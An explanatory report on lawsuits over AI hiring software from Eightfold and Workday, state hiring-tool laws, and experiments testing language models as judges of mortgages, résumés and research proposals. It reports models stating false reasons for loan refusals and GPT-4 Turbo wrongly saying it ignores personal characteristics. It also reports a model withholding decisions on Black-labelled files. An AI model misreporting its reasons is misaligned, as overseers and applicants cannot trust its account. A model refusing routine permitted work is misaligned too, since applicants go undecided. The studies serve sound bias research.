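Kistler and Bhaumik do not have to show that their scores were wrong or biased. They argue that Eightfold sells consumer reports, and so has broken the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 by ignoring the duties that come with them. The definition has several parts, and the applicants need all of them:

| Question | The applicants' argument | The argument against |
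|---|---|---|
| Does the score bear on "character" or "personal characteristics"? | It rests on inferences about a person's attitudes, abilities and future career. | Eightfold describes it as a match between a candidate and one job, not a score for the person. |
| Do employers use it to decide about jobs? | Recruiters mostly look at applicants near the top of the list. | This is hard to contest, since employers buy the software to rank applicants. |
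| Does Eightfold assemble or evaluate information on people? | It gathers data from many sources and its model evaluates them. | The software analyses what applicants and employers supply. |
| Does Eightfold provide reports to third parties? | It sells its assessments to more than 100 companies. | Each employer generates the output for itself, inside its own hiring system. |

Because the Act covers assembling *or* evaluating information, a company that gathered nothing might qualify as a reporting agency. In 2024 the CFPB advised that the seller of a hiring score could be one if it used data from other employers or public sources, or collected data to train the algorithm. The agency withdrew this guidance in 2025. Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026) points out that the withdrawal did not change the statute.

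Eightfold disputes both the central factual claims and the legal theory. A spokesman said the company works with data that candidates share intentionally or customers provide, and added, "We do not scrape social media and the like" (Kulp, 2026, *Job seekers are suing an AI hiring tool used by Microsoft*). In court, the company called the Act "a lasting solution — just to a different problem" (quoted in MLex, 2026, *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case*).

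Polenberg (2026), a trial lawyer who represents businesses, makes the fullest case against the applicants in *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit*. Polenberg would have a court ask who gathered and analysed the information, who delivered a report to somebody else, and who controlled the system. If PayPal wrote its own program to rank the résumés it received, it would not be a reporting agency, because it would not be reporting to anybody else. Polenberg argues that buying the program from Eightfold makes no difference, since PayPal still starts the process and decides what to do with the result, and that holding the seller responsible would make anyone who built an AI tool answer for whatever customers produced with it. Polenberg thinks legislators, not judges, should extend the law that far.

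This argument is probably right if Eightfold uses only what the candidate and one employer supply. Polenberg also argues that Eightfold doesn't choose whom to assess, because the software responds only when someone applies. But a credit bureau doesn't choose either, and it is a reporting agency because it sells lenders information it has gathered from many sources. The applicants' lawyers allege that Eightfold keeps each person's data and can use it again when she applies for other jobs. If that includes jobs at other companies, Eightfold passes information about her from one employer to another, as a credit bureau passes records of late payments between lenders.

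Eightfold might also rely on the exemption for information "solely as to transactions or experiences" between the person and the company making the report. This exemption lets a store describe its own dealings with a customer, for example. An application through an Eightfold web page might count as such a dealing, but the word "solely" would be a problem if any of the information came from GitHub.

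Eightfold moved the case from a California state court to the federal court for the Northern District of California, and in April 2026 asked the court to dismiss it. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard the arguments on 4 August and had not ruled by about the start of September, when Epstein Becker Green reviewed the case. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true, so the dispute over what Eightfold collects will matter only if the suit survives the motion.

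### Workday as the employer's agent

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023, saying that employers using its software had turned him down for more than 100 jobs. Three women have since joined him as named plaintiffs. The plaintiffs allege that Workday's tools score and rank applicants in ways that disadvantage protected groups, a claim based on the effects test that *Griggs* established for hiring.

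Suing the seller makes practical sense if many employers use the same tool. Suppose an applicant has a one in ten chance of an interview for each of 20 jobs. If 20 recruiters judge her independently, the chance that all of them reject her is 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent. If all 20 rely on the same score, one low score means 20 rejections, and the chance of that is 90 per cent. Real tools take account of the job, so the effect would be smaller. But a flaw in widely used software can hurt a person's applications to many employers, whereas a prejudiced credit manager in 1925 could shut someone out of only one store.

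Federal laws on job discrimination mainly bind employers, and Workday was not the one hiring, but the laws also cover an employer's agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, found it plausible that Workday's customers had delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* notes that her finding depended heavily on how much the software decides by itself. She did not accept that Workday was an employment agency. Epstein Becker Green's lawyers infer that a program applying an employer's own fixed rule, such as a requirement for a nursing licence, carries less legal risk for its seller than one that scores or ranks people.

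In May 2025 Judge Lin gave preliminary approval for a nationwide collective action on the age claim, without deciding whether the tools discriminate. It covers applicants aged 40 or over who applied through Workday's platform from September 2020 onwards and did not get a recommendation. Workday told the court that its customers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period, and that the group could include hundreds of millions of people. The final group will be far smaller, because many applicants send dozens of applications and only those who opt in become members. *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), by Seyfarth, a law firm that defends employers, complains that the judge gave more weight to the plaintiff's account of the products than to Workday's evidence.

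Workday then argued that the federal age discrimination law lets employees, but not job applicants, sue over unintended effects. It pointed out that Congress had failed to pass amendments that would have expressly covered applicants, and that courts no longer have to defer to an agency's contrary reading. Judge Lin rejected both arguments on 6 March 2026. Federal appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta have interpreted the law as Workday does, so the age claim could still fail on appeal.

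Her ruling of 22 June 2026 concerned California's own discrimination law. Workday said the law could not protect people who lived and were applying for jobs elsewhere. According to *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026), she disagreed because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters, so the alleged conduct took place in California. She also held that Workday is directly liable under that law for its own part in the decisions, whether or not its customers are liable. Texas's new AI law covers only intentional discrimination, so for an applicant there, the location of a software company's headquarters may now matter more than the location of the job.

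In the same ruling, Judge Lin let one plaintiff, Jill Hughes, argue that the tools penalize applicants with disabilities for signs of medical leave. The judge dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it. For the same reason, she struck a theory that Workday was liable as an employer because it uses the tools to hire its own staff.

Workday calls the claims false. According to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), the company says its technology "looks only at job qualifications" and ignores race, age and disability. That would answer a charge of intentional discrimination but not Hughes's claim, because a gap in someone's employment looks like a fact about qualifications and may also reveal an illness. Bill Fair made a similar point about scorecards in the 1970s, warning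 that banning a trait would not remove its influence.

Workday also says that it rigorously tests its products for harm to protected groups, but the plaintiffs will not see all of those tests. In May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over bias-testing data that its lawyers had curated (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). Epstein Becker Green adds that the plaintiffs can still obtain the underlying facts about how the tools performed and have their own experts analyse them. The ruling protects companies that test their tools candidly with their lawyers, but plaintiffs may have to pay to reproduce the results.

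### What a rejected applicant could gain

Suppose Ellen Marsh applies for an office job, and the illness that made her late in paying the furniture dealer also kept her out of work for five months. The employer's software gives her 1.5 out of 5, and she never hears back.

If Kistler and Bhaumik's theory succeeds, Marsh would learn about the score before an employer could reject her because of it. The employer would have to tell her, in a document containing nothing else, that it planned to get a report on her. It would also need her written authorisation and have to certify to the software company that it was following these rules. Before rejecting her, it would have to send her a copy of the report and a summary of her rights. She could also see her file at the software company and have it corrected if, for example, it included another Ellen Marsh's work history. Eightfold would have to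 delete any disputed label that it could not verify, and there is probably no record that could verify a label such as "introvert".

But her five-month gap is accurate, so it would stay in the report. The employer would not have to consider the reason for it, or hold the job open while she disputed something else in the report. She also might not learn that the gap had lowered her score, because the duty to give rejected applicants specific reasons applies to credit, not jobs. Pauline Kim, a law professor who spoke to Kulp, expects the Act to provide only limited transparency, probably too little to ensure that the systems are fair.

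The Workday plaintiffs are challenging how the tool treats the gap itself. If Marsh's illness counted as a disability, she could argue that the tool, without a good business reason, screens out people who have taken medical leave. A win could lead to a change in the tool, which would help applicants who never sued. But the case could be slow, since the two sides in Mobley's were still exchanging evidence three and a half years after he sued. Marsh would need data on thousands of other people and experts to analyse it. She would also have to know that software had rejected her. Experts told Reuters that many applicants don't know, which may explain why there have been so few of these suits. Mandatory notices under the Fair Credit Reporting Act would help applicants find out, so a win against Eightfold could make cases like Mobley's easier to bring.

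The two theories also put different pressure on sellers. Someone suing under the Fair Credit Reporting Act can collect between $100 and $1,000 for each wilful violation without proving that the score was wrong or that she would have got the job. If a court found that Eightfold had wilfully broken the Act for a million applicants, the minimum would be $100 million, the amount Equifax agreed to pay for its miscalculated scores, though each applicant might receive very little. Discrimination plaintiffs have the harder task of proving unequal results, but the remedy can address the decisions themselves.

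Employers may end up paying some of the cost of these lawsuits. Contracts for hiring software often shift the risk to the customer, according to the National Law Review, even as courts are making sellers more accountable. Some contracts cap what the seller owes at the customer's subscription fees. A company that paid $200,000 a year for a ranking tool might recover no more than that from the seller, even if the company owed millions in a discrimination judgment. These contracts leave employers only a little better off than Dun's subscribers in the nineteenth century, who had no claim on the agency for a bad report.

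### State laws on hiring tools

States have been writing rules for these tools while the lawsuits proceed, and most require notice. Since January 2026, employers in Illinois have had to tell applicants when they use AI in hiring decisions, but in June the state withdrew its draft regulations on what the notice must contain. Connecticut will require notices from October 2027 when a tool deals directly with applicants, and employers will not be able to cite the tool as a defence to a discrimination claim. In May 2026 Colorado replaced a law that would have made employers assess the risks of AI systems and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by them. The new law has narrower duties of notice and disclosure, which start in January 2027. California goes further. Its discrimination rules have covered automated decision systems since October 2025 and let the authorities consider whether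 anyone tested a tool for bias. From January 2027 its privacy regulations will also let applicants opt out of some automated decisions, with exceptions. ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026) argues that none of the state laws on AI in employment comes close to the obligations that sellers and employers would face if Match Scores were consumer reports.

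## Experiments with language models as judges of people and proposals

The plaintiffs suing Workday need the records of thousands of other applicants to show how its tools treat people like them. Testing a language model is easier, because anyone can send it two invented files that differ in one fact and compare the answers. Nobody could have tested a credit manager this way in 1925, because he would have noticed the same file under a new name. Most of the models in these experiments are general-purpose, and a lender or employer would probably adapt them before using them.

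### How a language model reaches a verdict

A clerk at the Example Bank added eight numbers, and any other clerk with the same form would have got the same total. To use a language model instead, the bank would send it the application with a question such as "Should this loan be approved?" The model would answer by calculating which words are likely to come next, after being trained first on a very large amount of writing and then on the kinds of answers people want.

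The model can process a letter about an illness, which the scorecard had no line for, but nobody estimated the model's weights from the bank's own accounts. On the Example Bank's card, a finance company loan lowered an applicant's score by 22 points, and the analyst could trace that figure to past borrowers. In a language model, the loan's effect depends on everything the developer used in training, and the bank can discover it only by experiment.

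A language model reads the bank's question along with the file, so rewording the question can change the verdict on the same file. The model's reasons also need separate checking, because they are more generated text and may not describe what produced the verdict. The reason codes that accompany a credit score come, however crudely, from the points that made up the total.

### Mortgage files that differ only in race

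Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, took 1,000 real American mortgage applications from 2022 and made six versions of each, labelling the borrower Black or white and assigning a credit score of 640, 715 or 790. They sent all 6,000 versions to GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, and asked whether to approve the loan and at what interest rate.

The model recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black borrowers than for white borrowers, about the same effect as taking 120 points off a white borrower's credit score. It also recommended interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher for Black borrowers. Both gaps were wider for people with weaker credit. For a Black borrower with a score of 654 and an average-sized loan, the extra interest would come to about $35,700 over 30 years.

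The researchers repeated the test on seven other leading models available in April 2024, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. All eight recommended higher rates for Black borrowers, but the approval results varied. One of Meta's models approved everybody. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus gave a usable answer to only 74 per cent of the files labelled Black, compared with nearly all of those labelled white. It often replied that lenders should not consider race, which is true but would have left Black applicants without a decision.

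No careful lender would state the borrower's race in the request, so the researchers also tried replacing it with a distinctively Black or white name. The approval gap shrank to 1.3 points and the interest gap to 0.10. That approval gap is close to what economists find among human lenders. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, finds that a gap of one to two points in refusals remains after accounting for observed risk factors, and that unobserved ones explain at least some of it. The comparison is rough, because real applicants are never identical, but it gives little reason to think that the model was much worse than the lenders.

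Bowen and colleagues then added the sentence "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each question. With race still in the file, the approval gap disappeared and the interest gap fell from 0.35 to 0.14 points. Telling the model to comply with fair lending law worked less well, removing about 70 per cent of the approval gap and 30 per cent of the interest gap.

The researchers also tested how well the model judged risk when the file didn't mention race, using 1,000 approved loans with the borrowers' true credit scores. The interest rates it recommended were strongly correlated with the rates lenders had charged. The recommended rates also helped to predict which borrowers would fall behind, even after the researchers allowed for the lenders' pricing. This is impressive for a model with no special training on loan records for the task. But lenders had approved every loan in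 the sample, so the test cannot show how well the model would judge the people they refused.

### Whether instructions and stated reasons can be trusted

*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), a later experiment, is less reassuring about instructions. It used 8,373 loan applications that real lenders had refused, all for homes in neighbourhoods with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. The researchers matched each neighbourhood with a mostly white one of similar relative income in the same metropolitan area. Four small models judged every application twice, with only the neighbourhood's income and minority share changed.

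Three of the four refused the minority-neighbourhood version more often. The widest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Meta's Llama 3.1 refused 54.7 per cent of the applications but only 34.0 per cent of the same applications with a white neighbourhood. The researchers then tried adding instructions. This is the average gap in refusal rates, in percentage points, for the three models:

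| Model | No instruction | Told to ignore the neighbourhood | Told to act as a fair lending examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 12.0 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
| Llama Open Finance | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |

A general instruction to be fair and obey the Equal Credit Opportunity Act raised Qwen's gap to 6.8 points. The researchers sent every model its instructions in the same format rather than the one its developer had used in training, which may have weakened the instructions' effect. Even so, a lender cannot assume that a sentence that worked on GPT-4 Turbo will work on another model. It would have to test its own wording on its own model, and again whenever it changed either.

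The models also had to give reasons for each refusal, chosen from the nine standard codes that American lenders report. One code is "credit history", which the files did not contain. Llama Open Finance, a version of Llama that its developer had adapted for finance, still gave that reason for 52.6 per cent of refusals in Black neighbourhoods in Georgia, and for 45.9 per cent of refusals when the same applicants were in white neighbourhoods. American law requires the reasons to be accurate, but a lender that copied these into its letters would have told people that their credit records had counted against them when nobody had looked at those records.

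The fourth model, Mistral, refused both versions at almost the same rate, so an audit that counted only refusals would have found little wrong. But when it refused both versions of an application in New York, it gave the reason "other" for 51.3 per cent of the versions in Hispanic neighbourhoods and 7.7 per cent of the matching versions in white ones. An applicant given that reason has nothing to correct or dispute. Instructions to be fair made this worse. "Other" appeared significantly more often for the minority neighbourhood in 20 of the 60 comparisons between groups without them, and in 35 with the general fairness instruction.

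The usual way to test a stated reason is to change a fact, see whether the verdict changes, and check whether the explanation mentions that fact. Agarwal and colleagues did this for the neighbourhood, but none of the nine codes names it, so the models could only have reported its influence by choosing "other". Their experiment therefore shows that the stated reasons failed to account for what changed the verdicts, but not what the models would have written if they could have answered freely. Bowen and colleagues got a free answer when they asked GPT-4 Turbo whether it would discriminate in evaluating loans. It replied that its responses "do not take into account any personal characteristics of individuals", but their experiment found that they did.

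The files in the 2026 experiment also lacked credit scores, savings and job histories, which may have made the neighbourhood count for more than it would in a full application. The researchers did not test larger models of the kind a big lender might buy.

Auditors can also measure how strongly a model favours the answer it gives. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) describes a mortgage test that recorded this when the model could answer only A for approval or B for denial. Suppose two applicants both get an A, one by a wide margin and the other barely. A count of approvals would treat them alike, but the second would be refused first if the bank changed its question slightly.

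### Résumés, names and ages

Economists have sent employers invented applications to measure how they respond to applicants' names. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 to 108 large American companies, which contacted applicants with distinctively white names 2.1 percentage points more often than those with distinctively Black names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) repeated the experiment with 14 language models in place of the employers. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of applicants who were identical except for their names, and answered yes or no to a phone interview.

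The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo from 2023, favoured white names by 2.1 points and men by 1.9 points. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by between 0.4 and 3.0 points, though two of those results could be due to chance. Most of the later models also favoured women. The newest OpenAI model in the group, GPT-5.4 mini, showed no measurable gap by race or sex, which makes it more even-handed on this test than the employers in the field experiment. Gao and colleagues point out that a preference for Black names is also unequal treatment.

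The bias against Black names in hiring has therefore faded, at least when the model sees little but a name, a job history and a school. This doesn't show that the later models are free of racial bias in general, because a model's results on one kind of decision are a poor guide to its results on another. The small version of Llama 3.1 had the strongest preference for Black names, but it also showed the widest gaps between minority and white neighbourhoods in the mortgage test by Agarwal and colleagues.

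Age bias has lasted longer. GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval 1.6 percentage points less often for 70-year-old borrowers than for 30-year-olds, and suggested interest rates 0.17 points higher. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) found a bias against older job applicants in models released since 2025. The study compared the base versions of ten models, trained only to predict text, with the finished versions, which developers had trained further to follow instructions. The researchers gave each model a job advertisement and two profiles and asked whom to call back, changing one applicant's name and graduation year. The finished versions were 3.6 per cent less likely than the base versions to choose an applicant over 45, and eight of the ten models shifted towards younger applicants.

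The developer of the Olmo family of models publishes versions from each stage of training, so the researchers could trace the bias to the stage when the models were trained on examples of good answers. That stage also brought the largest improvement in choosing applicants whose skills matched the job, so a developer could not simply skip it.

A model's assessment of a résumé can also depend on who wrote it. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) compares 2,245 résumés that people wrote before AI writing tools became common with equivalent versions written by language models. The researchers found evidence that a model's preference for its own writing can distort its assessments. To game a scorecard, an applicant had to know how it assigned points, but an applicant today might gain an advantage just by using the same chatbot as the employer, and someone who writes her own résumé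 may lose out.

### The same case judged again

A developer or user can set how random a model's answers are. With no randomness, the same request should produce the same verdict each time, and most of the mortgage and name experiments used this setting. Human experts cannot guarantee that consistency, and the judges in Meehl's book disagreed about the same interviews.

Bone and colleagues left the models' randomness on and ran every comparison 20 times, for a total of 121,600 requests per model. They measured how often the model chose each applicant, because a single answer would be partly luck. If a model picks one applicant over another in 13 of 20 runs, an employer that runs the comparison once has a 35 per cent chance of rejecting the person the model usually picks, and nobody would know that another run might have reversed the result.

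Removing the randomness hides this problem but does not solve it, because models can also favour whichever applicant comes first or second. Bone and colleagues therefore put each applicant first in ten runs and second in the other ten. If the model picked an applicant nine times when she came first and four times when she came second, a fixed setting would make it reject her every time she came second, because of the order alone. An employer can correct for this by asking in both orders and averaging the results. This is easy with a model, but it would be unreasonable to ask a manager to judge the same two résumés 20 times.

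### One model and many employers

When many employers use the same hiring tool, a flaw in it can hurt the same applicant at each of them. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposed that different tools could have a similar effect if they were built from shared parts, so buying from different suppliers may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) simulated a job market in which firms used the same model, models from one company, or models chosen at random. It drew on evidence that different companies' models tend to make the same mistakes.

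Bone and colleagues measured how often all ten of their models rejected the same applicant. The base models did so for 5.6 per cent of applicants, and the finished models for 17.3 per cent. If each model had chosen between the two candidates at random, all ten would have rejected about one applicant in 1,000. Much of the agreement is probably justified, since the finished models are better at recognising matching skills and so more often agree on the weaker candidate. But the rate ranged from 12.2 to 21.7 per cent across demographic groups, and most of that inequality came from age.

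The best evidence from real hiring concerns an older kind of software. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022, all screened by a company called pymetrics. Applicants played short online games, and for each job a statistical model compared their play with that of at least 50 current employees. The software did not recommend about 42 per cent of applications, which usually meant that no person considered them.

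Of the people who applied for ten jobs, 4 per cent received no recommendations. If each job had independently rejected 42 per cent of applicants, about one person in 6,000 would have received none. The difference may be partly due to rejected applicants continuing to apply, which makes those who reach ten applications an unrepresentative group. To avoid this problem, the researchers calculated how each applicant would have scored for every job. Every applicant would have been recommended for at least one. But to bring the share rejected everywhere below one in 1,000, applicants would have needed to apply for 25 jobs, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

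The researchers ran the same check on the field experiment with 83,000 invented applications, which mostly went to companies making their own decisions. The number of applicants rejected everywhere was almost exactly what independent decisions would produce. This suggests that the pattern comes from shared software, not from some applicants being hopeless. Pymetrics also contributed by reusing an applicant's game results for 330 days, so if someone played badly one morning, it could count against them in every application it assessed during that time.

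The records also show differences between jobs that the overall average does not show. Across all jobs, the software recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the four-fifths warning level. But the ratio fell significantly below that level for about one job in ten, and those jobs received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications.

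### Judging research proposals

Researchers can test a model's judgment more easily when measured results show which choice was better. A lender learns within a few years whether a loan was good, but someone choosing between two research proposals may never learn whether the rejected one would have worked, since nobody will carry it out.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested language models as judges of proposals for AI safety research. A language model wrote the proposals in response to questions based partly on real projects. Four experienced researchers independently scored each group of proposals, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues treated one pair's preferences as the correct answers and used the other pair's scores to estimate how often a human expert would agree with them.

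Before discussion, the experts agreed only 53 per cent of the time, barely above the 50 per cent expected by chance. After discussion, and counting only preferences that the researchers held with strong confidence, agreement rose to 68 per cent. Keeping only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five raised it to 77 per cent. On the 92 pairs that remained, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' choice 60 per cent of the time.

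With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between 40 and 60 per cent, so Fable 5 only just did better than chance and most other models did no better than guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near 50 per cent, although they were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. Baig and colleagues caution that the small number of pairs makes it hard to compare models.

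Readers objected to the comparison with humans because the experts had discussed their choices and the models had not. One reader also estimated that the experts had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. In a reply to the discussion of *TASTE*, its developers accepted that it would be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked the choice over. The published figures support the readers. If an expert working alone agrees with other experts 53 per cent of the time, a model that scores 60 per cent on the easiest pairs has not clearly done worse than one person could. Fable 5 also did better, at 69 per cent, on pairs of proposals that answered different questions.

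A larger test could reduce the role of luck. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,099 machine-learning proposals taken from papers submitted to a leading conference, and uses the reviewers' soundness scores as the right answers. But those scores, like the experts' preferences in the smaller test, are ratings, so a model that learned to match them perfectly would reproduce the reviewers' opinions, including any low scores they wrongly gave to good ideas.
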